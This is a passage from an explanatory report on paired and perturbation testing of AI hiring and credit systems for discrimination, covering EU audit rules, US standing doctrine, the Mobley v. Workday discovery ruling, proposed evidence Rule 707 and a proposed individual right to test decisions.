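The new law also generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms, whose testing rules are unfinished. For now, neither law requires insurers to report a quantitative test for racial bias.

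### Flexibility and comparable results

Lawmakers have good reasons not to write a specific test into law. A search engine and a video feed fail in different ways, so the same experiment may not suit both. Companies can also prepare for a published test, as Meta did in Japan. Amending a law takes years, while an auditor can adopt a better method the following month.

Under the Digital Services Act, the platform hires and pays the auditor, and the auditor can decide that reading documents is enough. A platform that would fail an experiment therefore has a reason to prefer an auditor who doesn't run one. Readers who see two positive opinions can't tell that one auditor measured behaviour while the other only checked that a menu exists.

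The case for a common test is strongest where every company has the same concrete duty. Facebook and TikTok, for example, are under the same ban on showing minors advertising based on profiling, so the Commission could publish one experimental design and ask every auditor to use it, with accounts and viewing histories that the platforms don't know in advance. Auditors need more room for judgement when a duty depends on the service, such as the duty to reduce risks created by its design, but they could at least report the smallest effect their tests would have detected.

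The AI Act could make test results comparable without prescribing a threshold. It could require every provider of a hiring tool to report the race gap and confidence interval from the same kind of paired test. One company could still choose a limit of one point and another a limit of half a point, but an authority could apply either limit to both tools.

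## Behavioural tests in court

A test result that satisfies an auditor may be of little use in a lawsuit. In the United States, someone with the right to sue has to bring the case, obtain evidence from the company, persuade the judge to admit it, and convince the judge or jury that it proves the claim. A case can fail at any of these stages even if the AI system discriminates.

### Who can sue over a test

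Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Testers' standing is open to question because they never wanted the job or the apartment. The Supreme Court considered the question in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, asked about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. Havens Realty's staff told her that none were available, but told Kent Willis, a White tester, that there were vacancies. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, whatever their reason for asking, so the Court held that the false answer was itself an injury to Coleman. Willis had received a truthful answer and could not sue on that ground.

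Employment law has no equivalent wording, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether testers who apply for jobs can sue. The Seventh Circuit allowed two testers to sue in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), but the D.C. Circuit had ruled against testers in a similar case in 1994.

Most paired tests of software involve no real applicant. When GPT-3.5-turbo rejected an invented candidate in the study by Gao and colleagues, no real person was denied a job and could sue over it. An organisation that pays for such a test would also have difficulty suing. In *Havens*, the Court allowed a fair-housing group to sue if the company's practices had impaired its counselling work. But in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it held that an organisation can't create standing just by spending money to gather information about a defendant's conduct. Tests with fictitious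 applicants are therefore most useful as evidence in a case brought by a rejected applicant or by the EEOC, which can sue in its own name.

### Matching the test to the claim

The EEOC brought such a case against iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In its 2022 complaint, the agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had in effect run a paired test by applying twice with identical information except for her birth date. The company immediately rejected her when she gave her real birth date, but offered her an interview when she gave a later one.

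One pair of applications was strong evidence in this case because the alleged rule was a fixed age limit, which would give the same result every time, whereas a language model can respond differently to the same input. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on how much the two applications proved.

A paired test like this one supports a claim of disparate treatment, and an impact ratio supports a claim of disparate impact. Other perturbation tests can help with a disparate-impact claim, because the plaintiff normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. In the earlier warehouse example, an expert could remove the employment gaps from the rejected women's applications and resubmit them. If the tool accepted the women, the plaintiff would have identified the rule about gaps as the cause. The employer would then have to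 show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Directional tests of whether the tool picks the better-qualified candidate are relevant to that defence.

Disparate treatment also requires intent, which is harder to establish when a model learned the behaviour from data than when an employer wrote the rule into the software, as iTutorGroup allegedly did with its age limit. An employer that bought a biased tool can say it neither knew nor wanted the tool to mark down certain names, and the law is unsettled on when a court should treat the tool's behaviour as the employer's intention. That defence becomes much weaker if the employer sees the test result and keeps using the tool.

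### Federal enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump directed them by executive order to give such cases low priority. In September the EEOC instructed its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department's legal opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's plan to rescind part of its Guidelines continued this policy.

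Employees and applicants can still sue for disparate impact themselves because Congress wrote it into the employment statute. Their main difficulty is getting the data, since they can't demand a company's records before suing, whereas the EEOC can demand them during an investigation. A paired test is more useful than an impact ratio to a federal agency that now pursues only disparate treatment.

### Getting the data in *Mobley v. Workday*

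Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join.

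To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how Workday's tools treated different groups of applicants, so they asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant records. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on May 29, 2026.

Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, protected the bias-testing data. Workday had said that its lawyers curated the data, that the overall purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed, and only outside the litigation.

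A party must produce documents it controls, but Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' applicant records on demand. When the plaintiffs had subpoenaed customers, however, some had told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work together to resolve this.

The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's EEO-1 reports, which break down a company's workforce by race and sex, and to its documents for the federal office that oversees contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so Beeler considered these documents relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities. But EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for applicant records, because calculating a selection rate requires knowing who was turned down.

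When Beeler issued the order, the parties were still exchanging evidence, and the court had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### What the privilege ruling encourages

The ruling is one magistrate judge's decision on a discovery dispute, and it doesn't bind other courts. It also depends on what Workday said about its tests. A company that tests its product mainly to improve it, or to publish the audit required by New York City's Local Law 144, would have a much weaker claim to privilege. The ruling also doesn't stop the plaintiffs' expert from testing the software, if they can get access to it.

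Even so, it gives companies a reason to have lawyers supervise their bias tests. Maatman and colleagues, who work for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to do this. A company can then advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results confidential. It can choose to disclose favourable results, so the public will tend to see those, but using them in court may oblige the company to hand over related tests as well.

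Some protection is arguably justified, because companies might test less if every result could be used against them. Lawmakers can keep that protection for legal advice and still require a separate test whose results go to a regulator. The EU's AI Act comes close to this for high-risk systems, because it will require providers to keep all their test reports in documentation that authorities can demand.

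### Getting a paired test admitted

A person who applied twice under different birth dates can testify about what they sent and what came back. If an expert sends thousands of fictitious applications and concludes that a tool discriminates, that conclusion is an opinion and must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

The party that calls the expert has to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. That standard has been in the rule's text only since 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided them before admitting the testimony. (Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules.)

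The table applies the four requirements to a paired test.

| Rule 702 requirement | What the expert should show | An objection that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The testimony will help the judge or jury decide a disputed fact | The pairs test the claim in this case | The plaintiff claims that a neutral rule excludes women, but the expert tested only names |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | There are enough pairs, names and types of job to detect a gap of the size in dispute | The expert used 40 pairs and one name per group |
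| It is the product of reliable principles and methods | The design is an established one, with random assignment and a known error rate | The expert tried several prompts and reported only the one that showed a gap |
| It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | The expert tested the version, instructions and cut-off score the employer used | The expert queried the underlying model and not the employer's product |

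The last requirement is often the hardest for an outsider to meet. Correspondence tests have a long history and their statistics are standard, so a company will find it easier to argue that the expert tested the wrong system than to attack the method. Vohra and Ravikiran found faulty name assignment in their own audit, which would also be a failure of application because the general method was sound.

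Federal civil procedure generally requires retained experts to disclose the data behind their opinions. The company's expert can therefore check the plaintiff's analysis, though the plaintiff can't check the company's privileged tests. An auditor who promised to keep the test items secret would need a protective order that lets only the two sides' experts see them.

### How much an admitted test proves

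Admitting a behavioural test as evidence means only that the judge or jury may consider it. How much the test proves depends partly on whether the case is about a general practice or one person's rejection.

In a class action over an employer's use of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model's average gap in favour of White-sounding names would bear directly on whether the practice was discriminatory. The same results would be weaker evidence if one applicant with a Black-sounding name sued over a single rejection. Civil plaintiffs generally have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). The model rejected about 2,400 of the applications with Black-sounding names and accepted 953 of those when they carried a White-sounding name. A different name would have changed only about 40% of the rejections, and some of those changes had nothing to do with race, so these figures alone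 would not show that the name decided this applicant's rejection.

The applicant's expert could strengthen the case by testing the real application repeatedly, which would give evidence about this applicant and not just the average. The employer could still argue that a recruiter decided independently, and the applicant would need the hiring records to challenge that.

### AI evidence without an expert

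An automated audit tool might report that a hiring product "shows no racial bias". If an expert relies on that report in forming an opinion, Rule 702 applies. It is less clear what happens if a company offers the report through an employee who only ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output offered without an expert, if that output would count as expert opinion coming from a person.

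The rule would probably not cover the tested hiring tool's answers, because a plaintiff offers a rejection as evidence of what the tool did, not as an expert opinion that the applicant was unsuitable.

The committee published the first draft in August 2025. It covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments. The draft drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). According to the law firm Proskauer, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that the draft could cover evidence courts routinely admit, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered the problem.

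In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require advance notice to the other side. A party offering AI output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but "in exceptional circumstances" a judge could rely on other proof.

Furman includes a draft explanatory note that would give behavioural tests a larger role. It suggests that judges consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether that evaluation matched the conditions of the case, and whether the output can be reproduced. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established. But an expert could still establish it by explaining how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low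 error rate. Tests of a system's outputs could then make up for the lack of an explanation of its internals.

The committee did not seek comments on the redraft and deferred it to an October symposium with technical experts. Before the symposium, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents corporations and defence lawyers, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether opponents could meaningfully test such evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes.

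Rule 707 remains a draft. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules. Until a new rule takes effect, judges must handle AI output under the existing rules.

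### Do claimants with evidence win more often?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. The cases concerned employment, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms, and 120 of them were resolved. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had full or partial access to evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Success meant a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least $50,000.

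The difference is striking, but it doesn't prove that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong. Claimants who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case, so it never counts as a loss. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and calls the findings diagnostic, not causal.

Stewart's classification of the cases adds to the problem. One person coded every case and, on recoding 50 of them two weeks later, gave the same answer on access in 47. This shows that the coder was consistent, but not that another person would agree. In borderline cases, the coder counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable allegation, and as having none if they had only a general complaint. This rule tends to put stronger cases in the group with access.

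Some classifications are also doubtful. Stewart treats six failed cases against online platforms as having had full access to evidence and attributes their failure to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for their users' content. In one of these, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled on the complaint, before the plaintiffs could obtain Twitter's internal evidence, and on grounds other than Section 230. Stewart's tables also give slightly different counts of the cases claimants lost.

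The success rate for claimants without access is especially uncertain because 17 of their 28 cases were unresolved. If all 17 succeeded, the rate would rise from 9% to 64%.

In the survey, government agencies and well-resourced public-interest groups had access to evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. Claimants with private lawyers lacked it in eight of theirs and won only one of those. This difference matters more now that federal agencies have withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement. If private plaintiffs replace the EEOC, more cases may fail for lack of data. Good explanations seem unlikely to make up for missing evidence, since four claimants in the survey received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

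### A right to test one's own decision

Stewart proposes letting people test a system without filing a lawsuit. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision would have 30 days to request access to a separate testing interface. They could change details in their own file and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internals or training data. The company would have to use the version of the model that made the original decision in the testing interface.

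Any of four results would give the person grounds for an appeal:

| Result of the test | Stewart's example |
|---|---|
| The decision changes | A later graduation year raises a score from 0.42 to 0.71, above the cut-off of 0.60 |
| The person's rank moves by more than 15 percentile points | A new name moves an applicant from the 23rd percentile to the 41st |
| The rank moves by more than 5 points when the person is within 10 points of the cut-off | An applicant at the 56th percentile falls to the 48th, with a cut-off at the 60th |
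| At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination | Terms associated with age repeatedly lower the score |

The company would have to justify the difference but not reverse its decision, which is an important safeguard because these thresholds would produce many false alarms. Each person could make up to 50 queries. If each harmless rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing a borderline decision, someone who tried 50 rewordings would have a 92% chance of finding at least one that did (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A better rule would require the person to test both the original and the changed version several times before appealing. The graduation-year example is also weak because a later date may conflict with the work history in the same file.

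Applicants might also use the interface to learn how to get a better score without becoming better qualified. Stewart answers that 50 queries are too few to map a model and that housing testers have worked since 1968 despite similar fears. But the limit is per person, so a thousand rejected applicants who shared their results would have 50,000 queries between them, which could be enough to train a rough copy of a simple model.

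Companies could cheat too, by making the testing interface fairer than the real service. Stewart suggests unannounced audits by regulators, mandatory logs and penalties for treating test queries differently. The applicant could also submit the original file unchanged. If the interface didn't reproduce the original score, and random variation couldn't explain the difference, the company would have to account for it.

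The right would cost applicants little but could be expensive for companies. A vendor that updates its model every week would have to keep about five versions available to cover the 30-day window, and keep any version under challenge for longer. A vendor that relied on another company's model might be unable to do this if that model had been withdrawn. Stewart would limit the burden by giving full access only in areas such as employment, housing and credit, with restricted access for insurance and content moderation.

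### Trade secrets and a European credit case

Stewart responds to concerns about trade secrets mainly by arguing that the interface reveals only outputs. European courts have faced the same conflict over explanations of automated decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien and Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. When the customer used EU data protection law to ask the credit agency how it had reached the result, the agency cited trade secrecy.

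The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might satisfy the duty by explaining how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is what a perturbation test measures. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

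This procedure avoids a choice between full disclosure and none, and customers can use it without proving discrimination. But the agency chooses which facts to vary. A customer who suspected that the score depended on their neighbourhood might learn only how a higher income would have changed it. Under Stewart's proposal, the customer could vary the address.
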